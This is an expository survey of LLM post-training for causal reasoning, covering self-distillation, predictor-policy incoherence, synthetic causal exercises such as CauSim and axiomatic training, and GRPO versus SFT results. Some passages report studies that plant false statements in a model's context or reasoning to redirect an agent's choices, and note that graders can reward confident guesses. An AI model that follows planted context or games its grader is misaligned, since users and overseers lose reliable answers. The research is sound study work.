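Developers now train language models in a similar way through on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates the text and a teacher model supplies probabilities for each next token. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) contrasts this with behaviour cloning, in which the student learns to copy text written by the expert. If the teacher has the same context as the student, it has no hidden information to pass on. But in one variant, self-distillation, the teacher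 is the same model with a worked solution added to its prompt, so it has information that the student lacks.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under a standard loss, such a student can at best match the teacher's probabilities averaged over the solutions that fit what the student can see. For the two doors, that average is ½ each. When both started from failed attempts by a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the teacher reached the right answer in 77% of cases with the hidden information, and the student reached it in 37% without it.

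There is a drawback to learning from someone who already knows. If the room with the two doors had a window that showed the prize, the expert would never bother to look through it, and a student that learned only from the expert's choices wouldn't either. The slot machine avoids this difficulty because every pull provides some information. (The experts that Lampinen and colleagues used did run experiments, because they started out ignorant.)

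Something similar seems to happen with reasoning models. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports that giving the teacher privileged information lowered the scores of models trained to reason at length by up to 17% in relative terms, and attributes the drop to the teacher no longer hesitating when it knows the answer. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that such training can suppress uncertainty and weaken reasoning on unfamiliar types of problems. So the teaching signals can correct false evidence without teaching a model to seek real evidence.

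### Expecting a weaker player to take over

Douglas and colleagues describe a second failure, predictor-policy incoherence, which can occur even when the model sees everything relevant about the world. A policy is the rule a model or agent uses to choose actions. In this failure, the model chooses as if someone with a worse policy would make its later moves.

Imagine a game with two openings. The risky opening always wins if good play follows, but only 5% of players manage that, and the rest lose. The safe opening wins 30% of the time however the player continues. Players choose each opening equally often. A developer trains a model on their games and then asks it for the moves of a player who wins. Among winning games, the risky opening accounts for

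0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30) = 1/7

so the model plays the safe opening about 86% of the time. As a description of past winners this is accurate. But after the risky opening, the same model, still conditioned on winning, would make only the good moves, since no other moves appear in winning games. It would win every time. The opening looks bad only because other people usually follow it badly.

The remedy that Douglas and colleagues study is to let the model play, keep the games it wins, and retrain it on those. In formal terms, a policy π is replaced by the policy of its own successes:

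G(π)(a | s) = P_π(a | s, R = 1)

where s is the current state, a an action and R = 1 means success. In the example, the first round of retraining raises the share of risky openings from 1/7 to 36%, because the model now follows them well. Three more rounds take it to 65%, 86% and 95%. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this step leads to an optimal policy in the limit, provided the original policy gave every action some chance in every state. Their proof covers games with finitely many states and moves and a success-or-failure reward at the end.

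Retraining a model on games it played itself also stops it from treating its own actions as evidence about facts it couldn't see, and this doesn't require an expert. The model's choices in these games are independent of the hidden facts, so learning to predict the results teaches it P(o | do(a)), the probability of outcome o if it takes action a. The developer doesn't have to know the hidden facts, but the environment must draw new ones for each game and show the real outcome of each action.

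### Tests on a padlock and tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested both remedies with small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Their method followed the Decision Transformer, which learns from records of games labelled with their results. To get good play, the user gives the model the label for a win and has it generate the moves.

In the first test, a padlock had 15 switches. Ten bits of its code never changed, and five were random in each game. The experts in the training games knew the whole code, but the model could learn only the fixed part. It therefore learned that the lock would open once an expert had flipped the last switches. Fine-tuning on the model's own games, with failures labelled as failures, reduced the error in its predictions of success from 1.39 to 0.18, on a scale where zero means the predictions match the true probabilities.

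Training on its own games made the model much better at recognizing that it might have failed, but barely raised its success rate at opening the lock, from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05% of the time. Most of the skill had come from expert demonstrations.

For the second test, a model learned from all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and then played to win against random opponents. Counting a draw as half a win, its average score when it went first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining. Its score when it went second rose from 0.62 to 0.68, although it always went first in the retraining games. The direct measure of incoherence compares the model's moves when asked to win with its moves when not asked. Incoherence fell after the first round and rose after the second, ending slightly higher than at the start for games in which the model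 went first. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees coherence only in the limit, but it means that the main evidence is the better scores, which could partly reflect extra practice on winning games.

### When the false evidence disappears

If the expert acted only on what the model can see, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. They also nearly agree when the context reveals what else the expert knew. A long bug report may contain everything its author knew about the fault, so the model's own guesses would distort little. Ortega and colleagues accept that the effect may be negligible in many practical domains for this reason. Larger models may also benefit if they extract more from the same context, but only when the context contains the relevant information.

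The expert may also have been unaware of the hidden factor. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes this case from one in which the expert could see the factor. A factor the expert could see leaves traces in the history that an imitator can use, but one that nobody saw only contaminates the demonstrations, and asking the expert would not reveal it.

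Ortega and colleagues' formulas assume that every consequence of the evidence is already worked out. But a model often has to write intermediate steps to reach a conclusion, so it can get new information from its own text. If it has just calculated that 17 × 23 = 391, it should use the result, trusting it only as far as its arithmetic is reliable. It should put no trust in a measurement it invented, even if the two sentences look similar.

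### What ordinary post-training supplies

Supervised fine-tuning on human answers doesn't fix the original problem, since the people who wrote the answers may have looked things up. Reinforcement learning comes closer because the model continues from its own words and then receives a score. If guessing an author and building on the guess scores lower than admitting doubt, training will discourage such guesses. But many graders score only the final answer, and a rater who can't check who the author is may reward a confident guess.

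In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the student model starts a multi-turn task and a stronger model takes over at a random step. The stronger model shows how to continue from the student's mistakes, but unlike Ortega's expert, it works from the same history as the student.

Success with such methods doesn't prove that hidden information was the problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) points out that learning from a teacher's feedback on the student's own text can beat copying the teacher even when teacher and student have the same architecture, and attributes the advantage to random errors in the teacher's output.

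More direct evidence comes from planting text in a model's context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. Each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and checked only whether each new step was right given the total before it. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, and even models with over 200 billion parameters were affected. Nothing about the task was hidden, so the errors falsely suggested only that the writer was careless. The result is therefore closer to predictor-policy incoherence than to the two doors.

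The "thinking" versions of Qwen3, trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Training for success may have weakened the models' tendency to continue a text in the most likely way, or the models may have avoided the errors because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context and they worked out each turn from scratch. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason first, which supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

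Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared how models respond to the same error in a user's message and in their own unfinished answer. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own answer. Adding the word "Wait" removed most of the gap, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error. Tsui attributes the problem to fine-tuning data with almost no self-corrections, and training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the gap by 76%. This partly fits Ortega's account, because when the example answers are nearly always right, a statement's appearance in the assistant's turn is good evidence that it is true. However, when the error was in the user's message, the model also had a fresh turn in which to reply, so the speaker's identity may not explain the whole difference.

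*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models tended to stick to their own earlier answer when they could see it. Seeing the answer made no significant difference when the researchers attributed it to another model. Another model's answer should have more influence than a model's own, because the other model might know something new, whereas repeating one's own guess adds no evidence.

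*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) comes closest to testing a false observation. At various points in an agent's reasoning, the researchers inserted a sentence claiming that it had looked at the grid again, which it had not, and that a different move was correct. When the planted move differed from the one the agent would eventually have made, the agent's preferred move always switched to the planted one if it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%. Even at 95% or above, it switched 62.5% of the time. The researchers used a neutral sentence as a control and attribute the effect mainly to what the planted sentence claimed.

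### Recognizing its own words

A model can apply different rules to its actions and observations only if it can tell them apart. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that post-trained models often can. The study measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many next tokens and low when it favours a few. Five instruction-trained models each had lower entropy when reading their own answers than when reading answers from the other four. A base model, which had only pretraining, showed no difference.

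The checkpoint of OLMo-3 (32 billion parameters) taken after supervised fine-tuning recognized its own text only in the assistant's turn. After DPO, the model also recognized it in other positions, and RLVR strengthened the effect. Training on text from other sources was therefore enough to start the effect, which one might not expect given the argument for retraining on a model's own actions.

Recognition alone doesn't solve the problem. A model whose entropy is lower after its own words could be carrying out a plan, which is harmless, or becoming surer of a guess. G. and Lindsey did not test agents, whose context mixes their own words with search results and files.

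Some models can also tell whether they intended a word. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's answer, and the model later called it an accident. When they also added a representation of bread to the model's earlier internal activity, it accepted the word as intentional. Ortega and colleagues had drawn a similar comparison with the brain. The brain keeps a copy of its motor commands so that it doesn't mistake its own movements for outside events, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

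Predictor-policy incoherence needs a different test, because a model may correctly identify which words are its own and still mispredict what it will do next. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) trains one model both to act and to forecast its next several actions, with the forecasts trained on its own successful attempts. This brings its predictions closer to its behaviour, at least in successful attempts. To measure incoherence directly, one could ask a model how likely it is to win after the risky opening, then let it play on from there many times and compare the forecast with how often it wins.

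## Training on causal problems with computed answers

A model can learn from its own games of tic-tac-toe because the rules determine who won. Most causal questions can't be checked this way, because trials are slow and expensive, and no record shows what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment.

A computer program can calculate the answers to causal questions about an invented system. It runs a case, changes one variable, and runs the case again with the same random inputs. The second run gives the exact counterfactual outcome. The program can therefore produce any number of causal exercises with an answer key.

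Many rules of causal reasoning, like those of arithmetic, don't depend on the subject. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, give the example that correlation need not mean causation, whatever the variables are. A model might therefore practise such rules on invented systems and then apply them to real ones.

### How to make a causal exercise

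The details vary between projects, but a typical recipe has six steps:

1. Sample a graph and give its variables meaningless names, for example ZAV → MIP → TOL.
2. Assign mechanisms. Say that ZAV is on or off at random. MIP is on if ZAV is on or if MIP's own random switch is on. TOL is on if exactly one of two things is on, MIP or TOL's own random switch.
3. Draw a question. In one case ZAV and MIP were off and TOL was on. Would TOL have been on if ZAV had been on?
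4. Compute the answer. MIP was off, so its switch was off. TOL was on without MIP, so its switch was on. With ZAV on, MIP would also be on, and TOL would be off because both MIP and its switch were on. The answer is no.
5. Put the problem into words, or leave it as code. Varying the names and phrasing makes it harder for a model to rely on either.
6. Split the exercises by graph, so that the test uses systems absent from training. Otherwise a model might do well by remembering a system.

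### Teaching one rule at a time

*Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (Vashishtha, Kumar et al., 2024) leaves out the mechanisms and teaches single rules about graphs. One is transitivity: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. A training example reads "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3? Yes." The right answer is "yes" whenever a path of arrows leads from the first variable in the question to the second.

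Transitivity doesn't hold in every causal system. Suppose a switch moves a heater between low and medium, and an alarm sounds only when the heater is on high. The switch affects the heater and the heater affects the alarm, but the switch never affects the alarm. The researchers exclude such cases by assumption.

They trained a transformer with 67 million parameters from scratch, so that it couldn't have learned the rule from other data. The training set had 175,000 examples about chains of three to six variables. In one version of the data, every arrow pointed forward, so the earlier name in a chain always caused the later one. A model could then get every training answer right by comparing the names' positions in the text. Two other versions included chains with some arrows reversed at random, so this shortcut failed.

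The hardest combined test had reversed arrows, shuffled sentences and up to nine variables. With nine variables, the model trained on forward chains got 61% of answers right and the best model trained on mixed chains got 76%. Guessing would get about 50%, and GPT-4, with no examples in its prompt, got 90%. Another test used branching graphs with 1.4 arrows per variable, while the training graphs had at most one. The mixed-chain model that did best on small graphs got 88% right with five variables but only 68% with twelve. So the small model learned to apply the rule beyond its training graphs, but less reliably as the graphs grew.

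It also scored up to 94% on fully reversed chains of six variables. Reversing arrows at random sometimes reverses a whole chain, and one of the mixed training sets contained about 12,000 fully reversed chains, although the paper describes this structure as absent from training.

The second rule, d-separation, connects a causal graph to the correlations it produces. Two variables are d-separated by a set of others if that set blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. There are two ways to block a path:

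- If the path contains a chain (X → M → Y) or a fork (X ← M → Y), including the middle variable M in the set blocks it. In the clinic's records, severity is the middle of a fork between treatment and recovery, and comparing patients of equal severity blocks that path.
- If the path contains a collider (X → M ← Y), it is blocked as long as the set leaves out M and all of M's effects. Two dice are independent, but they become dependent once someone knows their sum. If the sum is 7 and one die shows 3, the other must show 4.

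If a set of variables d-separates two others, those two are independent once the values in the set are known. Pearl's back-door criterion uses "block" in the same sense as d-separation does.

A typical exercise would give the graph "X causes Y. Z causes Y." and ask whether Y d-separates X and Z. It doesn't, because Y is a collider. The small model did much worse on the d-separation rule than on transitivity. On branching graphs, the version that did best with five variables was right 70% of the time, but it fell to 54% with ten variables and 52% with twelve, which is close to guessing. GPT-4 scored between 52% and 62% throughout.

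Fine-tuning a pretrained model worked better. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from chance level to 80% accuracy with five variables and 67% with twelve. On d-separation questions from CLEAR, a separate benchmark with different wording, its accuracy rose from 60% to 70% on yes/no questions and from 33% to 50% on multiple-choice questions, although it had trained only on yes/no answers. These gains may reflect only a few more correct answers. GPT-4's scores on the same questions, 63.33% and 36.67%, match 19/30 and 11/30, so the test may have had only a few dozen questions.

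### Inferring causes from correlations

In Jin and colleagues' exercises, the solver reads which variables correlate and which are independent, but doesn't see the causal graph. It then judges whether a causal claim follows.

Suppose A and B both correlate with C but are independent of each other. If there are no hidden variables, only one graph fits, A → C ← B, so "A directly causes C" is a valid conclusion. Now suppose all three correlate, but A and B are independent given C. Three graphs fit: A → C → B, A ← C ← B, and A ← C → B. A directly causes C only in the first, so that conclusion doesn't follow from the correlations.

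The researchers generated all 6,325 distinct graphs with two to six variables. They used d-separation to work out which correlations each graph would produce, then grouped graphs with the same correlations. A claim counts as valid only if it is true of every graph in its group. They used templates to turn the results into 207,972 problems, about 19% of which have valid claims.

Seventeen models, all from 2023 or earlier, performed close to chance. Fine-tuning greatly improved scores on the original test. According to *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025), a fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large reached an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's "valid" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of valid claims it finds. But when Jin and colleagues renamed the variables or reworded the problems, the fine-tuned models failed. Neither change affects the logic, so the models must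 have depended on details of the text.

The original test may also have been too easy because of how the researchers split the data. Each group of six-variable graphs yields 90 questions about the same set of correlations, and the researchers drew test questions at random from the pool. For nearly every six-variable test question, the training data therefore included dozens of questions that stated the same correlations in the same words.

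Vashishtha and colleagues tested their Llama model on these problems without training it on any of them. Its F1 score was 0.18 before fine-tuning, 0.20 after training on d-separation, and 0.37 after training on transitivity, compared with 0.29 for GPT-4. Roughly 15% of the test claims are valid, so answering "valid" every time would score about 0.26. Training on transitivity produced a real gain, but the final score is still low. Training on d-separation helped surprisingly little, given that the rule is central to the problems, but the model had learned it imperfectly and from fewer examples (175,000, compared with 300,000 for transitivity).

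Another option is to give the model the procedure. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024) breaks each problem into eight fixed sub-questions that follow a standard algorithm for finding causal graphs. Google's PaLM 2 was close to 100% accurate with up to four variables and less accurate with five or six. It also solved two problems written as everyday stories, although the worked examples in its prompt used only symbols. Two stories are very little evidence, but they suggest that a model following explicit steps may handle rewording better than one that learns to answer directly.

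### Pairing what happened with what would have happened

*Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains models on pairs of questions about the same case. In its main puzzle, four people receive candies at a party. Anna is happy with at least 4 and Bill with at least 6. Dave is happy if he gets at least 10 or if Anna and Bill are both happy.

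Suppose Anna gets 2 candies, Bill 7 and Dave 5. Dave isn't happy, because Anna isn't happy and he has too few candies himself. If Anna were happy regardless of her candies, Dave would be happy too, so her happiness would have been sufficient for his in this case. It would be necessary in a case where both were happy and Dave would not have been happy if Anna weren't.

A model has to answer both questions correctly to recognize that Anna's happiness was sufficient here. Separate accuracy scores for the two questions don't show how often it gets both right. The researchers therefore also measure an inconsistency rate, the share of cases in which the model's two answers imply the wrong relation. Their main figure averages this rate over necessity, sufficiency and two similar relations for cases where only one of the two people is happy.

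They trained Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model, in three main ways:

- For SFT, another language model wrote explanations that led to the computed answer.
- For DPO, Phi-3 answered each question several times, and training favoured its correct answers over its wrong ones.
- For paired DPO, it answered both questions in one dialogue, and training favoured pairs of answers that got the relations right.

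When models were tested on the causal relationship used in training, learning from only factual or only counterfactual questions reduced errors on that type of question but didn't improve consistency about sufficiency. SFT on both types improved consistency but not counterfactual accuracy. Ordinary DPO on both improved consistency a little, and paired DPO clearly improved consistency and both factual and counterfactual accuracy.

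The researchers then tested the model on relationships that training had not covered, using three more realistic problems: choosing breast cancer treatments, diagnosing faults in power lines, and answering a school maths question. The table gives average error rates relative to the untrained model's, so a value above 1 means training made the model worse.

| Trained on | Tested on | SFT | DPO | Paired DPO |
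|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | A → B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| A → B | another cause of B | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| A → B and B → C | A → C | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| A → B and A → C | B → C | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| A → C and B → C | A → B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| A → B | another effect of A | 1.17 | 1.62 | 2.04 |

Combining two known links into a longer one worked fairly well. Moving to a new effect of the same cause made every trained model worse, and paired DPO doubled the errors. This may be because the model had learned the rule for one effect and kept using it when asked about another. Paired DPO was the best of the three only in the two tests that required working out one link from the other two, so its advantage in the candy puzzle didn't generally carry over.

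Some of the successful transfer also has a simpler explanation, which is that the factual question stays the same when the effect does. SFT on factual questions alone reduced the relative error to 0.60, close to the 0.53 from SFT on both kinds of question.

The candy puzzle also leaves out abduction, the inference of hidden facts, because the question lists everyone's candies.

### Simulators grown one variable at a time

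*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) includes that missing step and also uses larger systems. It has language models write structural causal models as Python programs, in which each variable has its own random input.

Writing a large system in one go often fails. When the researchers asked for a connected system of 20 variables, GPT-5 succeeded in 50 of 100 attempts and Qwen2.5-7B in 5. They therefore start with one variable and grow the system:

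1. A planning call sees a summary of the current system and proposes one new variable, with its causes and effects.
2. A second call writes the code. It sees the full functions only for the variables that the new one will affect, because those functions have to change.
3. An ordinary program checks that the graph has no loops, that the parts connect as planned, and that the code runs. If a check fails, the model tries again.

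Every intermediate version is kept as a complete system, which gives exercises of graded size.

Language models also translate the systems between code and prose. Translating code into prose produces exercises in ordinary language whose answers the original program can still compute. To check the translation, a model turns the prose back into code and the researchers compare the two programs. Translating prose into code lets researchers build systems from existing knowledge. Adding one variable at a time helped here too. Qwen2.5-7B correctly converted the NIH Stroke Scale, a set of rules for scoring the severity of a stroke, in 52 of 100 attempts with this method, compared with 20 when it wrote everything at once.

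For a counterfactual question, the checking program tries possible values of the hidden inputs, keeps those that reproduce the observed case, and reruns the system with the change. More than one outcome may be possible. In the earlier example, if ZAV, MIP and TOL had all been on, there would be no way to tell whether MIP's own switch was on, so MIP and TOL might both have been on or both off without ZAV. CauSim accepts either answer. The model therefore has to find one possible hidden state, but it doesn't learn to give probabilities or to say that the evidence leaves the question open.

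### Learning from its own correct solutions

The main model, Qwen2.5-3B, attempts questions, the program checks its answers, and supervised fine-tuning then trains it on only the correct attempts. Nobody has to write worked solutions, but the model can learn only from problems that it already solves some of the time.

The order of the problems matters. The researchers compared four curricula of 64,800 questions each. In the first, the model attempted systems of two variables and trained on its correct solutions, then the improved model attempted systems of four, and so on up to eight. In the second, the untrained model attempted systems of every size, then trained on its correct solutions from smallest to largest. The third used only the smallest systems, and the fourth used only the largest. The first curriculum gave the best results.

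However, the four curricula had equal numbers of questions but not necessarily equal numbers of correct solutions. Before training, even the larger Qwen2.5-7B solved about 62% of problems with two variables and 10% with eight. A model that improves before it reaches the problems with many variables keeps more correct solutions to them for training. The benefit may therefore come partly from these extra solutions and partly from the gradual increase in difficulty.

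After training with the best curriculum and the most data, the model took tests on new systems of one to ten variables, written as code. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly at the first attempt:

| Model | Nonsense names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.73 | 18.26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.18 | 31.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no CauSim training | 22.48 | 28.90 |
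| Qwen3-4B, no CauSim training | 25.83 | 39.59 |
| GPT-5.5, no CauSim training | 44.73 | 60.88 |

An answer counts as correct only if every variable in it is right, so a model that got each of ten variables right 95% of the time, independently, would solve only about 60% of the problems.

The small model came close to GPT-5.5 on problems with nonsense names, the kind it had trained on. On medical systems its gain was about half as large, and Qwen3-4B, a newer model without this training, did better. Astorga and colleagues did not match the models on size, pretraining or settings, so the table can't show how much computation the training saves. Comparing the same model before and after training is more informative. Training a Llama model of similar size gave similar gains.

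The skill also transferred from code to prose. On medical systems described in words, the untrained model averaged 12% across the ten sizes. Training on nonsense code raised this to 31%, but training on nonsense prose only to 19%. A model trained on code and then prose reached 34%, though it had seen twice as many questions.

On problems from outside the project, the training mostly made the model more likely to produce answers that it could already find occasionally. On ASIA, a published network of medical variables, the model's accuracy at the first attempt rose from 4% to 15.5%, but the share of questions it solved at least once in several attempts rose only from 22% to 23.5%. That share changed similarly little on other outside tests.

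A model can also write its own exercises. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 29% to 34% on counterfactual questions after training on systems it had generated, and to 36% after training on systems generated by GPT-5. Because a program computes the answers, a weak model can write uninteresting exercises without making the answers wrong.

Variety seems to matter more. The researchers also trained on systems from a simple generator that combined all causes with the same logical rule, "or" in one version and "exclusive or" in the other. Average accuracy on outside counterfactual problems was then 11% to 12%, about the same as the untrained model's 11%. With systems written by a language model, it was 18%. A generator with many kinds of rule would be a fairer comparison.

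### Calculating effects or finding causes

Most of these exercises give the model the causal system and ask it to work out a consequence. In the clinic example, the difficulty was knowing which causal system had produced the table. A model can become very good at tracing changes through a known system without learning anything about how to identify an unknown one. The main objection to the comparison with arithmetic is that a table of patient records, unlike a sum, may not contain everything needed to find the answer.

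One reply is that language models are weak at calculation. Astorga and colleagues point out that knowing the laws of motion isn't enough to tell where a ball would have landed after a harder push. The invented-world experiments described earlier support this, since models there had learned individual links but had trouble combining them into chains. Exercises with computed answers give models practice at combining links.

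This reply is weaker when the model can run code. A Python interpreter would solve CauSim's coded interventions perfectly, so the model would mainly need to translate the problem into the right program. Astorga and colleagues treat that translation as separate from causal reasoning and use it to make data, but in practice it may be the more useful skill to train.

A second reply is that simulators can start from real knowledge, but converting a description into code can't add causal knowledge that the description lacks. The stroke scale, for example, has a rule that automatically gives a patient at the lowest level of consciousness the top score for sensory loss. A program built from the scale's rules shows how one score affects another and the total, but not what causes strokes or what would help a patient.

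The stronger reply is to change the exercises so that the model sees only observations or can request interventions. The generator knows the true system, so it could still compute the right answer. Jin and colleagues' problems already hide the graph, but their fine-tuned models had trouble with new wording, which shows that this is harder to teach robustly. Astorga and colleagues suggest, as future work, having models ask for missing causal information.

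Such exercises would also need hidden confounders, which all three projects that train on graphs or simulators leave out. Jin and colleagues tell the solver that no hidden variables exist, Vashishtha and colleagues assume the same, and CauSim rejects any system in which two variables share a random input. The method doesn't require this restriction. A generator could give two variables a common cause, omit it from the question, and accept "the data cannot determine this" as the answer whenever systems with different effects fit the data equally well. For small systems, a program could find those cases by checking every graph that fits the data, including graphs with hidden causes.

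## Rewards for correct answers compared with worked solutions

Once a program can compute the answers to causal exercises, developers can use those answers to prepare worked solutions for SFT or to reward a model's own attempts through RLVR. Worked solutions can show a model steps that it would never find alone, whereas rewards indicate which of its own attempts succeed. CauSim falls between the two, since it trains a model to imitate only its own correct attempts.

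Three recent projects compared training with rewards for correct answers to training on worked solutions, using causal problems. In all three, rewards did much better in some conditions, but the results seem to conflict on small models and on counterfactuals.

### How GRPO uses rewards

All three projects use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the variant of RLVR that judges each attempt against the average for its question.

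Take the reward that Lu and colleagues use, which is 0.8 for a correct probability distribution plus 0.2 for the right format. Suppose a model makes four attempts. The first is correct and scores 1. The other three have the right format but the wrong numbers, so they score 0.2 each. The mean is 0.4, and each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the mean:

Attempt 1: 1 − 0.4 = +0.6

Attempts 2, 3 and 4: 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2

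Training then makes the tokens of the first attempt more likely and those of the others less likely. Many versions also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The sample standard deviation here is 0.4, so the advantages become +1.5 and −0.5.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a false step in an attempt that still reaches the correct answer, and it penalizes the sound steps in a derivation that ends with an arithmetic error. The method relies on good steps appearing more often in successful attempts than in failed ones.

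If all four attempts are wrong but readable, each scores 0.2, which is also the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The same happens if all four succeed. If three attempts are wrong but readable and the fourth has no readable answer, the three score 0.2 and the fourth scores 0. The mean is then 0.15, so the three wrong answers each get an advantage of +0.05 and become more likely, which teaches the model to format its answers but teaches it nothing about causes.

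Larger groups of attempts are more likely to include at least one success. Lu and colleagues use 32 attempts per question. If a model solves a question 5% of the time, four attempts have a 19% chance of including a success, and 32 attempts have an 81% chance. At a 1% success rate, 32 attempts have only a 28% chance.

GRPO also limits how much one batch of attempts can change the model. For each token, it compares the probability under the updated model with the probability under the model that wrote the attempt. If A is the advantage, training tries to increase

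min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.28) × A)

where "clip" keeps the ratio between the two limits. When A is positive, there is nothing more to gain once the token is 1.28 times as likely as before. When A is negative, the pressure stops once the token's probability has fallen to 0.8 times its old value. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, uses the same kind of limit but trains a separate network to estimate the advantages instead of averaging over a group.

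### Transfer to unfamiliar programs

In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether either kind of training teaches abduction, the step of inferring hidden facts from what happened. Their exercises are short Python functions with a visible input x and a hidden input r. The model sees the code, the value of x and the output, and has to say what the output would have been for a different x and the same r.

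Suppose a function returns the last digit of x × r, where r is a digit from 1 to 9. With x = 2, it returned 6, so r must be 3 or 8. With x = 3, it would have returned 9 or 4, so a correct answer has to list both.

If the question reveals r, the model does not need abduction, and the task becomes a question about an intervention. Models that were strong in 2025, such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, were 25% to 40% less accurate when r was hidden.

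The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 models on functions built from if-else statements. For SFT, the models copied reasoning from a stronger model with 32 billion parameters. For RLVR, they made 24 attempts per question and earned the reward for an exactly correct set of answers. The tests included longer if-else functions, functions with three hidden inputs, and functions with while loops, which never appeared in training. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers:

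| Model | Training | If-else | Longer if-else | Three hidden inputs | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 5.3 | 12.8 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| 1.5B | SFT | 44.4 | 32.0 | 20.7 | 2.4 |
| 1.5B | RLVR | 20.2 | 39.6 | 25.2 | 4.2 |
| 3B | None | 11.8 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 3B | SFT | 53.2 | 34.7 | 21.6 | 2.2 |
| 3B | RLVR | 55.2 | 39.3 | 35.9 | 10.5 |
| 7B | None | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
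| 7B | SFT | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| 7B | RLVR | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |
| 32B teacher | n/a | 69.1 | 77.9 | 47.9 | 63.1 |

RLVR beat SFT on every unfamiliar kind of program, at every size. SFT still improved scores on longer programs and on programs with extra hidden inputs. It lowered scores only on while loops, where the 3B and 7B models were already near zero. These results are more mixed than the summary by Vashishtha and colleagues, which says that SFT improves performance on familiar problems and reduces it on unfamiliar ones. RLVR also transferred only modestly to loops, with a best score of 10.5%. The teacher could solve 63% of the loop problems, but the models trained on its solutions to if-else problems did not gain that ability.

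The clearest difference was on word problems, where RLVR on code improved the models' accuracy, more so for larger models, and SFT on code did not. In one problem, Ravi orders six catering trays at $68 each with a 14% discount, plus an unknown fee per tray, and pays $353.88. The task is to find what 11 trays would have cost. Without fees, six trays would cost $350.88, so the fees come to $3, or 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays would therefore have cost $643.28 + $5.50 = $648.78.

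The researchers also had o4-mini rate each solution's plan separately from its calculations. On unfamiliar programs, SFT models often abandoned the right plan. Some assumed an arbitrary value for r, and others tried every possible value or got lost in unnecessary cases. RLVR models more often inferred r, changed x and recomputed the output in the right order, but they made many calculation errors on loops and on programs with three hidden inputs. These ratings are weaker evidence than the scores because they come from a language model, but they suggest that the procedure RLVR taught carried over to new problems better than the calculation skill it required.

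### Five methods on one model

Chen and colleagues compared more methods, using a dataset called CauGym. Each question gives a causal graph and some probabilities, and asks for one of seven quantities. One is the average treatment effect, which was 15 percentage points at the clinic. Another is the probability of necessity. For the clinic's severe patient, this was the chance that she would not have recovered without treatment, which was between 40% and 100%. Because the data often determine only such a range, the questions ask for an upper or lower bound.

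All the methods started from the same 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, after a short round of SFT called a cold start. The researchers then trained separate copies with SFT, DPO, PPO, GRPO and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO). KTO is similar to DPO but learns from single solutions labelled good or bad instead of pairs. Training went through 3,500 questions three times, with two solutions per question for DPO and KTO.

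The table shows accuracy on CaLM, an existing benchmark, and on three altered versions of its questions. In the "confounders" version, the solver has to adjust for a common cause. Of the other two versions, one adds irrelevant data and the other removes necessary data.

| Training | CaLM | Confounders | Irrelevant data | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | 51.0 | 39.2 | 50.1 | 51.9 |
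| DPO | 52.4 | 39.0 | 48.3 | 55.3 |
| KTO | 57.4 | 38.2 | 51.3 | 56.6 |
| SFT | 70.2 | 53.9 | 66.3 | 54.4 |
| PPO | 92.1 | 80.8 | 88.9 | 78.2 |
| GRPO | 93.5 | 86.5 | 92.0 | 86.5 |

The missing-data result is interesting because a good causal reasoner should notice when it lacks the information to answer. But the prompt specified what to write in that case, so the test doesn't show whether the models would raise the problem unprompted.

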